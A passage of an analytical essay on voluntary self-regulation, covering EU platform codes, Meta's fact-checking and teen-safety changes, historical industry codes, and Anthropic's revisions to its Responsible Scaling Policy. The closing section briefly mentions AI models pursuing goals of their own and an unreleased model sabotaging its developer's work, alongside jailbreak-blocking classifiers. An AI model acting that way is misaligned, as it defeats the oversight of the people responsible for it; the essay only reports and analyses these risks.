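The approaching deadline also gave companies a reason to promise less. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube, and would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before they carried legal weight. Google had accepted those commitments while they were purely voluntary. Companies may scale back a voluntary pledge before legislators can turn it into law.

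The first test under the revised hate-speech code ran in November and December 2025. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), the platforms still reviewed most reports within 24 hours. Every tested platform except X (formerly Twitter) disputed a significant share of the reports or classed them as errors. Many of the errors seem to have come from charities using the wrong reporting channel. Electron Libre reports that platforms removed 60.6% of the posts and calls this a slight decline since 2022, but the Commission says its new method rules out comparisons with earlier rounds.

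The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, for €120 million against X. It found that X's paid-for blue ticks misled people about who was behind an account, that X's advertising archive was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers seeking public data. The disinformation code also covers advertising archives and researchers' access, but X still had those duties under the act after leaving the code. The fine came two and a half years after X left, however, and was not for leaving hate speech or falsehoods online.

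The Commission also reached a preliminary view in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram made reporting illegal posts confusing and unnecessarily difficult. If that's right, it is a serious failing under the hate-speech code too, because a promise to review reports quickly does little for people who give up before sending one.

### Meta's reversal in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. Meta had started the fact-checking programme in December 2016, after critics blamed Facebook for spreading false stories during that year's election. The replacement was Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections that appear only if people who usually disagree with each other rate them as helpful.

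Meta also dropped several restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. It would stop searching automatically for less serious violations and act on them only when someone reported them. It kept the automatic searches for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, and, for now, its fact-checkers in other countries.

The measures that survived correspond fairly closely to what the law requires. No American law requires a platform to check facts, and the First Amendment would probably bar one. Federal law does require platforms to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, and their usual immunity from liability for users' posts doesn't extend to federal crimes. In Europe, the Digital Services Act would have made it risky to abandon fact-checking without a convincing replacement.

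Meta's moderation doesn't perfectly match its legal obligations. No American law required it to look for scams, though advertisers and users would have complained if it had stopped. The looser rules on hateful speech also applied in Europe, where Meta still had to deal with reports of illegal posts but could leave up posts that were cruel but legal.

Online privacy programmes faded when Congress lost interest, but in Meta's case political pressure had shifted towards less moderation. A company that moderates because of political pressure can be expected to moderate less after such a shift. Republicans, who had accused the platforms of censorship for years, were about to control the White House and both houses of Congress. Trump answered "Probably" when a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to threats Trump had made against him.

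Zuckerberg gave a different reason, that Meta had been removing too much. The company said it had taken down millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of them might not have broken its rules. Some of the rules were also mistaken. For several months in 2021 Facebook removed claims that the Covid-19 virus was man-made, but it stopped when governments and scientists began to take a possible laboratory leak more seriously.

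This is a good argument against some of what Meta used to do. It would be odd to criticise a company for correcting a rule that silences lawful speech without preventing harm. Meta later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while violations stayed about as rare, apart from small rises in bullying and graphic violence. But Meta measures violations against its own rules, which it had just relaxed, so some posts that counted as violations in December no longer counted in February.

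The argument also doesn't cover everything Meta changed. The new rules allowed users to describe gay and transgender people as mentally ill, which was a deliberate choice to permit more insults, not a way to make fewer mistakes. Whatever one thinks of that choice, the old policy was not durable. Meta had spent eight years building its fact-checking programme and ended it in its largest market with one announcement.

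### The Oversight Board

Meta had set up the Oversight Board, which might have slowed the change down. The board began hearing cases in 2020 and consists of outside experts such as lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Meta pays for it through an independent trust. Users can appeal to the board when Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one, and Meta has to obey the board's ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law.

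The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta has to reply within 60 days but doesn't have to adopt them. In the board's best-known case, in May 2021, it upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Trump after the attack on the US Capitol but said the suspension couldn't be open-ended. Facebook then set the length itself, at two years.

The board had no say in Meta's January 2025 changes. That April it criticised the company for announcing them "hastily" and for publishing nothing about whether it had first considered their effect on human rights. On the same day it ruled that Meta should have taken down three posts from the anti-immigrant riots in Britain in summer 2024. It could overrule Meta on those posts but had no power to restore the fact-checkers or the old rules on hateful speech.

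The board helps people whose appeals succeed, and its published reasoning gives outsiders some insight into how Meta makes decisions. But it hears only a tiny fraction of disputes. Even a fully independent outside body can have little influence if the company decides which questions it may settle.

### Instagram's Teen Accounts

Meta announced Teen Accounts for Instagram in September 2024 and said it would move all teenagers onto them automatically. The accounts are private by default and limit who can message the teenager. Instagram prompts teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes of use each day and mutes notifications between 10 pm and 7 am. Anyone under 16 needs a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

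The announcement came just before a House committee considered the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take care that their design doesn't seriously harm children. The Senate had passed a version in July by 91 votes to 3. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), published by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, says the timing was almost certainly deliberate. More than 40 states had also sued Meta the year before the announcement over the effects of its apps on young people.

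Fairplay's report contains the most thorough outside test of these tools. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director turned whistleblower, ran a first round in March 2025. He and Cybersecurity for Democracy, an American research centre, repeated it in June and July. They tested 47 of the 53 safety announcements on Meta's website, leaving out the rest mostly because they weren't really about safety.

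For each tool, the researchers set up accounts that posed as a teenager, a parent or a stranger. They recorded their screens while acting out three situations: a teenager using the app normally, a teenager trying to get round the restrictions, and a stranger trying to reach the teenager. They rated a tool red if it no longer existed or if someone could get round it in less than three minutes, yellow if it worked but had serious limits, and green if it worked as Meta described.

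The researchers rated 30 tools red, 9 yellow and 8 green. Nine of the red tools never appeared during the tests and seem to have been discontinued. In March an adult could message a teenager who didn't follow them, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta had apparently fixed this by the summer. Daily Sabah reported that a filter for bullying messages didn't react even to the phrases Meta had used to advertise it in a press release. Night-time muting and parental approval of settings both worked.

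Meta said the report "repeatedly misrepresents" its tools. As the BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims* reports, the company objected that some of the supposedly missing tools, such as the "Take a Break" reminder, had become part of other features. It also said teenagers with the new accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

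Meta has a point about how the researchers counted. Announcements of a reminder and of private accounts each count as one tool, although private accounts probably protect many more children. The ratings are also strict, since a tool that reduced harm without preventing it could get no better than yellow. At least 17 of the 47 tools, including the 8 rated green, therefore did something useful. A restriction that a determined 15-year-old can evade in two minutes may still protect one who never tries. Fairplay and its partners also campaign for stricter laws, although the research centre took no position on them.

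Meta's reply didn't address the main finding, that many of the tools it advertised to parents did not do what it said. If its accounts have reduced unwanted contact and late-night use, Meta is in the best position to prove it, because it records what its users do. Fairplay points out that the company prefers to announce how many tools it has released. According to TribLive, Meta has not disclosed what share of parents use its parental controls. The researchers acknowledge that their tests can't measure how often children come to harm.

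### The same problem on other platforms

Child-safety features on other platforms have failed tests too. From December 2025 to June 2026, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University tested 86 such features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Fifty-one failed, according to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. Adults on Snapchat could find teenagers' accounts and message them freely. Egypt Independent reports that when someone using a child's account began typing "eating disorder" into Instagram's search bar, the app suggested misspellings that got past its own filter.

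The researchers also counted a working feature as a failure if it was buried so deep in the settings that a child was unlikely to find it. That is a reasonable test of whether a feature protects children, but it means the reported failures may include features that work. The companies disputed the results, but Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* notes that the *New York Times* reproduced them. Engadget corrected its story after implying that an Instagram feature had failed when the study said it worked.

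Britain's Online Safety Act already requires platforms to protect children from harmful material. The regulator, Ofcom, asked the big platforms to go further. Meta agreed to give children's Facebook feeds the protections Instagram already had. TikTok and YouTube did not promise any significant changes and said their feeds were already safe.

### Verdicts and a $17 billion settlement

Teen Accounts did not end the American lawsuits against Meta. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that the company had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties. In August a judge added $567 million, most of it for treating young people, according to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M*. A Los Angeles jury had also found Meta to blame in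 a social media addiction case, and the company appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

The states' own case went to trial in California on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that a separate deal with Texas brought the total to about $18 billion, and that the limits on teen use are now legally binding, whereas earlier ones were company policy.

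The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists terms that go well beyond Teen Accounts. After an hour on Instagram, teenagers used to get a message suggesting they leave. Under the settlement, they lose access to Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day, and between midnight and 6 am, unless a parent lifts the limit. Meta must also block notifications at night and during school hours, and hide like counts. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and can take concerns directly to the states.

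If other platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit will drop to one hour and its night-time block will run from 10 pm to 7 am. A platform that restricted teenagers on its own might send them to TikTok, which would hurt its business and do the teenagers little good. Chemical companies and comic-book publishers faced the same problem when they tried to hold themselves to a standard that others could ignore.

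The settlement requires Meta to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Meta could meet this target with poor responses, which is also a weakness of the EU's hate-speech code. The auditor may be able to check the quality of the responses, since the settlement gives it wide access to Meta's records.

It isn't clear how much the trial influenced Meta's decision to accept these limits. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, who credits both the damaging evidence coming out in court and a bill pending in California. Either way, Meta accepted the limits only once refusing them could cost it billions.

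The settlement also raises a free-speech problem. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some critics think the states obtained concessions that courts would have struck down if a law had imposed them. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's law on violent video games. A company can agree to limits that a legislature couldn't impose, but teenagers and the people who want to reach them had no part in the negotiations.

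Meta still faces lawsuits by individuals and school districts, which the settlement does not resolve, according to PPC Land. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company settled, during the trial, with a teenager who blamed Instagram and Facebook for her mental health problems.

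## What separated the measures that worked and lasted from those that did not

Instagram's Teen Accounts began without an independent auditor or penalties, and many older voluntary measures had similar gaps. The table compares them on six markers that might explain why some worked or lasted and others didn't.

A measured outcome is a figure, produced regularly, for the conduct or harm the measure was supposed to change. A penalty counts only if someone has imposed it. Costs are hard to undo if a company can't recover them by dropping the measure. A dash means there was little to preserve.

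| Measure | Changed conduct | Lasted | Measured outcome | Outside verification | Penalty used | Gatekeeper | Standing threat | Costs hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film code, 1930–34 | Little | – | No | Weak | No | No | Yes | No |
| Film code from 1934 | Yes | About 20 years | No | Yes | Yes | Until 1948 | Until 1952 | No |
| Comics seal, 1948 | No | – | No | Briefly | No | No | Yes | No |
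| Comics Code, 1954 | Yes | Decades | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Faded | No |
| Age limits on game sales | Yes | At least a year | Yes | Yes | Bad publicity | Partly | Until 2011 | Partly |
| UK loot box principles | Little | – | A few audits | A few audits | No | No | Weak | No |
| Responsible Care: pollution | No | – | Yes | From 2005 | No | No | Weak | No |
| Responsible Care: accidents | Probably | Unclear | Yes | From 2005 | No | No | Yes | No |
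| INPO | Probably | Yes | Secret grades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| NASD and dealers' spreads, to 1994 | No | – | No | No | Rarely | Yes, by law | Yes, but unused | No |
| SEC bank programme | Little | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Weak | No |
| Network Advertising Initiative | Briefly | No | No | Promised only | No | No | Faded, then returned | No |
| TRUSTe seal | Little | – | No | Paid for by members | Rarely | No | Weak | No |
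| EU hate-speech code | Yes, at first | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Teen Accounts | Partly | Too early to say | No | By campaigners | No | No | Yes | No |

No single feature separates the successes from the failures. A standing threat of regulation was present in both groups, since that threat produced most of these measures.

### Penalties

Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Michael Lenox, considers a direct penalty for breaking the rules the most important feature of effective programmes. In his account for Tuck School of Business, he also lists impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum where members can negotiate new rules as the programme grows. He finds that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, because antitrust law restricts what associations can do.

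The history of the film code supports him. Studios ignored the code while its reviewer could only plead with them, but obeyed once he could withhold a seal they needed. A penalty that is never imposed is much less effective. Britain's press regulator, IPSO, can fine newspapers up to £1 million, but it had never done so by the time *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019) reviewed about 100 sources on self-regulation for the British government.

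But penalties can also drive members away. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, interviewed more than 40 people about Responsible Care in Australia and about a third as many in the United States. He concluded that the tougher the programme became, the more companies would leave, while a programme weak enough to keep everyone would achieve little. Penalties can also be misused, as when the NASD pursued the small traders its dealers disliked. And Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents without expelling anyone, so penalties aren't always necessary.

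*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on programme rules, combining 103 studies of 23 programmes. Participants did better environmentally and financially in programmes with more rigorous internal rules. That supports King's general view, but rigour covers several mechanisms, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of penalties.

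### Outside verification

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides compared participants and non-participants in voluntary environmental programmes, using data on more than 30,000 firms. According to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), non-participants performed 7.7% better than participants, and 24% better than firms in programmes that let members monitor themselves. Worse performers may have chosen the laxer programmes, but that would also be a reason to distrust programmes without outside checks.

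Adding an outside checker doesn't always help. Researchers found no measurable improvement after Responsible Care made certification compulsory. Work cited by McEntaggart and colleagues suggests that outside monitors tend to be more lenient when the firms they check pay them directly, when they have to compete for business, and when they have known a firm for a long time. Highly trained auditors led to greater improvements, probably because they could also give the firms useful advice.

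TRUSTe depended on fees from the websites it certified and almost never revoked a seal. The FTC's young shoppers had no conflict of interest, and they tested whether a shop would sell them the game rather than whether it had a written policy. Outsiders can therefore learn little from an audit unless they know who pays the auditor and what the auditor examines.

### Threats and surveillance

The Network Advertising Initiative is the clearest evidence that a standing threat matters, because its rules weakened when Congress lost interest and recovered when the FTC returned to the issue. Two studies in the British review also support this. One found that the possibility of government action affected how strict an industry's rules were more than damaging publicity campaigns did. The other, a laboratory experiment, found that the threat of punishment alone could improve self-regulation.

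Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested what makes companies keep promises to police their own compliance. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had made such promises. They compared how well facilities followed through when regulators watched them closely or loosely, and when they had promised with or without an explicit threat of penalties.

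Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep their promises to self-regulate if they were under heavy surveillance, and less likely if they had volunteered under an explicit threat. Facilities with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through, which makes self-regulation a doubtful remedy for the worst offenders. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

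Regulators may save explicit threats for facilities they already distrust, so the result doesn't prove that threats backfire. All the facilities were also subject to a binding law, so even those that received no explicit threat knew that a regulator could punish them. The study shows the value of a regulator who keeps watching, but it is weaker evidence about voluntary rules with no law behind them. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, Short suggests that activists can also provide some of the surveillance.

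The threat of regulation may achieve little by itself, as the case of British pub companies shows. The government told them to treat their tenants better or face regulation, set a deadline, and gave them another chance when they missed it. The companies were slow to revise their codes of practice and faced little effective penalty for refusing to comply. The government brought in statutory rules in 2016.

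A threat can also fade or change direction, as it did before Meta dropped its American fact-checkers.

### Gatekeepers

Gatekeepers can keep a rule in force after politicians turn to other issues. Comics wholesalers did so for years after the Senate hearings. Gunningham thought large chemical companies could enforce standards on smaller ones in the same way, and that this was the only part of Responsible Care that could compel reluctant firms. Dow, for example, audited new customers before supplying them with hazardous material. Another producer said it hired the carrier "least likely to put our products into the Houston Ship Channel" rather than the cheapest one.

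This leaves nobody to discipline the large companies themselves. Gunningham notes that even a willing gatekeeper may hesitate to drop a cheap supplier unless it is confident its competitors will do the same. Gatekeepers may also profit from the conduct they are supposed to stop, as Apple and Google do from loot boxes. They lose their power when companies find another way to reach customers. Comic shops gave publishers such a way, which undid the Comics Code.

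A strong gatekeeper that is willing to enforce a rule is difficult to fake. A company can easily write a penalty clause for itself, but it can't easily fake a cinema chain's refusal to show its films. But a gatekeeper will enforce a pointless rule as effectively as a useful one.

### Measured outcomes

The film and comics codes changed what people saw even though nobody published regular figures, so a measure can work without anyone tracking its results. But without that data, it is much harder to show that the measure worked and easier to overestimate what it achieved. Dietz and Biber-Freudenberger's *Is private sustainability governance a myth* analysed the conclusions of 175 articles on certification schemes for farming and other primary production. Those conclusions were significantly more sceptical in studies that measured final results than in studies that measured intermediate steps.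 They were also more sceptical when the improvement was expensive for producers.

Companies can easily choose figures that make them look good. An interviewee in *A critical interrogation of the legitimacy of commercial actors in food policy* recalled that one of the world's largest food retailers had met its targets on salt, sugar and fat before it announced them. A reader would have seen precise targets that were fully met, although the pledge had changed nothing.

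A figure can also draw effort away from harm that attracts less attention. One study in the British review found that companies in a voluntary environmental programme reduced air pollution but not water pollution. The researchers suspected this was because water pollution was less visible and so did less damage to a company's reputation.

### Costs that are hard to undo

Spending that a company can't recover is central to the preemption model of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, but few of these cases involved much of it, so they hardly test the idea. Age prompts on shop registers may have helped the age limits on games outlast the threat of a law, whereas Meta could end its American fact-checking with one announcement. But the film and comics codes lasted for decades without any large investment that their members couldn't recover.

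Whether a measure saves money may matter more than whether its cost is sunk. A Massachusetts law required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but did not require them to carry out the plans. In a survey three years later, according to McEntaggart and colleagues, 81% of companies expected to carry out at least a few of their projects, and 86% said they would keep planning even if the law stopped requiring it. Two thirds reported savings. Companies may have exaggerated their intentions, but saving money is a believable reason to continue.

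King gives a similar example from Port Lincoln in Australia. The fishermen there already knew that lobsters were valuable, so no regulator had to convince them of it. They agreed to catch fewer and earned more, because the lobsters they left behind produced more eggs.

### Who suffers when a measure fails

Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution, although the same association ran the codes for both without penalties. Of the six markers, only the standing threat differed. Companies could expect lawsuits after an accident, but the law left several of the chemicals they released unrestricted. This difference was probably only part of the reason, because an explosion also harms the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

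Gunningham argues that an industry's self-regulation can succeed on its own only when private and public interests largely overlap, there are few companies, and all of them believe that one company's failure could ruin the rest. Nuclear utilities met all three conditions. The chemical industry included many small firms with no public name to protect, and some were too short of money to care much about the industry's reputation in ten years' time. Gunningham reports that by the early 1990s, a recession and fading memories of Bhopal had already weakened commitment even among large companies.

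British egg producers also had a strong incentive to make their scheme work, because a salmonella scare had cut their sales. The British Lion scheme began in 1998 and requires vaccination and regular independent audits. It came to cover about 85% of British eggs. The government had publicised its concerns but apparently never threatened a law. In 2017 the food regulator said that even people vulnerable to infection could safely eat these eggs raw or lightly cooked. McEntaggart and colleagues count the scheme as highly successful.

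This makes the other markers harder to interpret. An industry that loses money from its own safety failures has good reason to accept inspectors and penalties, and might have improved without them. Strict rules may therefore partly reflect that the problem was easy to solve.

### Combining industry rules with the law

For industries whose interests don't match the public's, Gunningham proposed co-regulation, in which the law would set minimum results for every company, whether or not it joined the industry's programme. The industry's codes would describe approved ways of achieving those results, and a company that used another method would have to show, if challenged, that its method worked as well. A body separate from the trade association would run the programme, because an association that also lobbies against regulation has conflicting aims.

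Independent auditors and community groups with access to company information would check compliance. The government would review the results and keep the power to punish companies that broke the rules. It would stop routinely inspecting companies in the programme so that inspectors could concentrate on those outside it.

The proposal deals well with free riding, because a company couldn't escape the minimum standard by staying out. Its weakest part is ending routine inspections. American members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies in 1990, and Short and Toffel found that companies keep their promises when regulators watch them. Lighter inspection does attract members. In Germany, which offered lighter inspection, 6.5% of potential participants had joined a European environmental scheme in 2000, compared with 0.25% in Britain. Those figures don't measure how well the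 members performed.

The think tank interface recommends independent monitoring of the EU's codes for online platforms, to measure each code's effects as well as whether companies followed its procedures. It also says that voluntary rules should add to binding ones without replacing them.

### Reasons to doubt the markers

Fifteen cases are too few to reliably separate the effects of six markers, especially when several appear together, as they did in Hollywood in 1934. The cases are also famous, and programmes that worked or died quietly are easy to miss. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous.

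Comparisons within one industry are more reliable because they hold more of the circumstances constant. The film code before and after 1934, and the two comics codes, suggest that enforcement and gatekeepers matter. Target refused to sell adult games to children but sold them R-rated DVDs, even though the cashier and the age limit were the same, which suggests that attention matters too. None of these comparisons provides much evidence about sunk costs.

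*Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention* (Heenan, Hart and colleagues, 2024) reviewed evaluations of 126 public health measures on tobacco, alcohol, unhealthy food and pollutants. Evaluators judged self-regulation ineffective in 93% of 27 cases and government regulation effective in 64% of 90 cases.

The gap between self-regulation and government rules is large, but it overstates what changing the regulator would achieve. Food and alcohol more often had self-regulation, while tobacco and pollutants more often had government rules, so differences between the products may explain part of the gap. The review also counted some measures more than once and accepted the evaluators' verdicts without judging their methods. Many evaluations included too little detail on monitoring and enforcement to show whether either would have made a failed code work.

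Britain's Public Health Responsibility Deal, which invited companies to make health pledges from 2011, was led by the government but had no penalties. *How commerce influences health and oral health* reports that it did not meet its objectives. That failure could have been predicted from the markers, but one failure is weak confirmation when most voluntary health measures fail.

Specialists haven't settled the question either. Maman and Feldman, in *Self-Regulatory Efficiancy*, write that it is still unclear which factors make self-regulation succeed. King says in the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that "we don't know enough about how self-regulation is sustained".

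### Questions to ask of a new commitment

When most of the harm falls on people outside the companies, the two features that come closest to being necessary for a measure to work are independent checks on what companies do and a real consequence for breaking the rule. An association, a gatekeeper or a regulator can impose the consequence. For the measure to last, whoever imposes the consequence also has to stay interested after the scandal has left the news.

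Safety measures benefit from investments that are hard to reverse and from measured outcomes, but some worked without them. Measured outcomes and outside verification are the easiest features to imitate, because a company can choose a target it expects to meet anyway or pay a friendly auditor to examine paperwork. Penalties are easy to write down, so they matter little unless someone enforces them.

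A reader could put these questions to any new commitment:

1. What harm should it reduce, and does anyone publish a figure for that harm that could show the commitment failing? Would the company have met the target anyway?
2. Who checks compliance, who chooses and pays the checker, and can the checker examine what the company does and publish the results?
3. Has anyone paid a penalty for breaking it?
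4. Who could refuse to deal with a company that breaks it, and would refusing cost them money?
5. Which legislature, regulator or court could act if it fails, and is that body still watching?
6. How quickly could the company drop it, and what would the company lose by doing so?
7. If it fails, does the company suffer most of the harm, or do other people?

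## AI companies' own safety frameworks and how they have changed

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first frontier safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what safeguards it applies if it finds them. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By early 2026 twelve companies had one, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. No law required the early frameworks, though some governments now require large developers to publish one.

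### How a framework works

A safety framework sets out in advance what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous in a particular way. Anthropic's framework, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

Staff test new models for such abilities. If they can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, the company adds safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate AI models that read conversations and block dangerous content. They also include security to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The company also looks for jailbreaks, ways to bypass a model's restrictions.

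The tests are rarely conclusive. Anthropic (2026) admitted that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A trial in a real laboratory gives better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time it ends.

Much therefore depends on who decides whether a model is safe enough, and at both Anthropic and OpenAI those people are also responsible for its commercial success. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. The board and the trust must approve a decision only when it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose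 much of the risk anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board committee oversees them.

### The promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards to keep the risks at an acceptable level. If a model was about to cross a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop until they were.

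Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to define them as it learned more. Its promise to pause therefore covered future models for which nobody had yet written down what would be safe enough.

It also had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used this exception, it would also lobby the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that the exception was in a footnote, that many people took the promise to be binding, and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

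The company revised the policy often.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy, with the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals' conduct; full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two thresholds for AI that automates AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
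| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause; new public goals and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New definition of the threshold for automated research |

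Some of the early changes followed lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and doubled the time allowed between tests so that staff wouldn't have to rush. Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard. Each change may have been sensible, but Anthropic could relax a requirement whenever it became inconvenient to meet.

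### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping the ASL-3 protections it already had. Security strong enough to stop government-backed hackers from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations on its own.

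Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon build one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained that risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies in the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies have similar capabilities and at least one of them is careless.

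In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it might pause in other cases too. Version 3.4 (2026) says that the company "would strongly consider pausing". It would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken this promise, because it could consider a pause and decide against it. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December 2026.

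Anthropic offered more openness in exchange. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must state whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, used eight claims to argue that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own, and listed ways the argument could be wrong.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal from February 2026 was to find jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported success in October, but Anthropic had set the goal, run the comparison and judged the result itself.

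### Whether one company's pause would reduce the risk

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the total risk depends on what every developer does. Suppose three companies sell models that could help someone make a weapon. If one withdraws its model, an attacker can use either of the others, so the danger may hardly fall. The company that paused would also lose money and influence, and could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In Anthropic's view, the companies with the weakest protections would then determine the pace of AI development.

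The argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a company's model is well ahead of its rivals', withholding it protects people until those rivals catch up, which is why version 3.0 retains a commitment to delay in that case. A pause would also remove the risk that a company's own unreleased model sabotages its work, whatever its rivals were doing. And Anthropic has a strong interest in believing that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier.

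Another of Anthropic's reasons was that a heavy penalty for crossing a threshold gave the company an incentive to decide that it hadn't crossed one. Some of the strongest safeguards were also more than any single company could put in place. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

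Anthropic also gave government inaction as one reason for weakening its promises, blaming an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which the federal government cared more about competitiveness than about safety. This partly fits the preemption model of Maxwell and colleagues, which predicts that voluntary promises will weaken when the threat of a law fades. But California, New York and the EU had by then adopted rules on frontier AI, and Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built, giving up only its promises about future ones.

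Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They argue that a pause by a leading company would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might have persuaded governments and rivals to act together. A company that reports high risk but carries on is unlikely to have the same effect. Other companies may also copy the weaker promises without copying the risk reports. Anthropic could have offered less demanding commitments instead, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

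They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Its chief executive has since campaigned more. In November 2026, he proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Williams and Freund ended up more positive about the new policy because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for a company to be honest than to retain a promise it wouldn't keep. That is a fair defence of the new text, but it also implies that the old promise had never meant much. Anthropic withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. In version 3.0, the company said that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals raced ahead, had "not yet arisen".

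### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

The new policy made a practical difference within nine months. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that the other dangers would arrive before anyone was ready. Under version 2.2, the next threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

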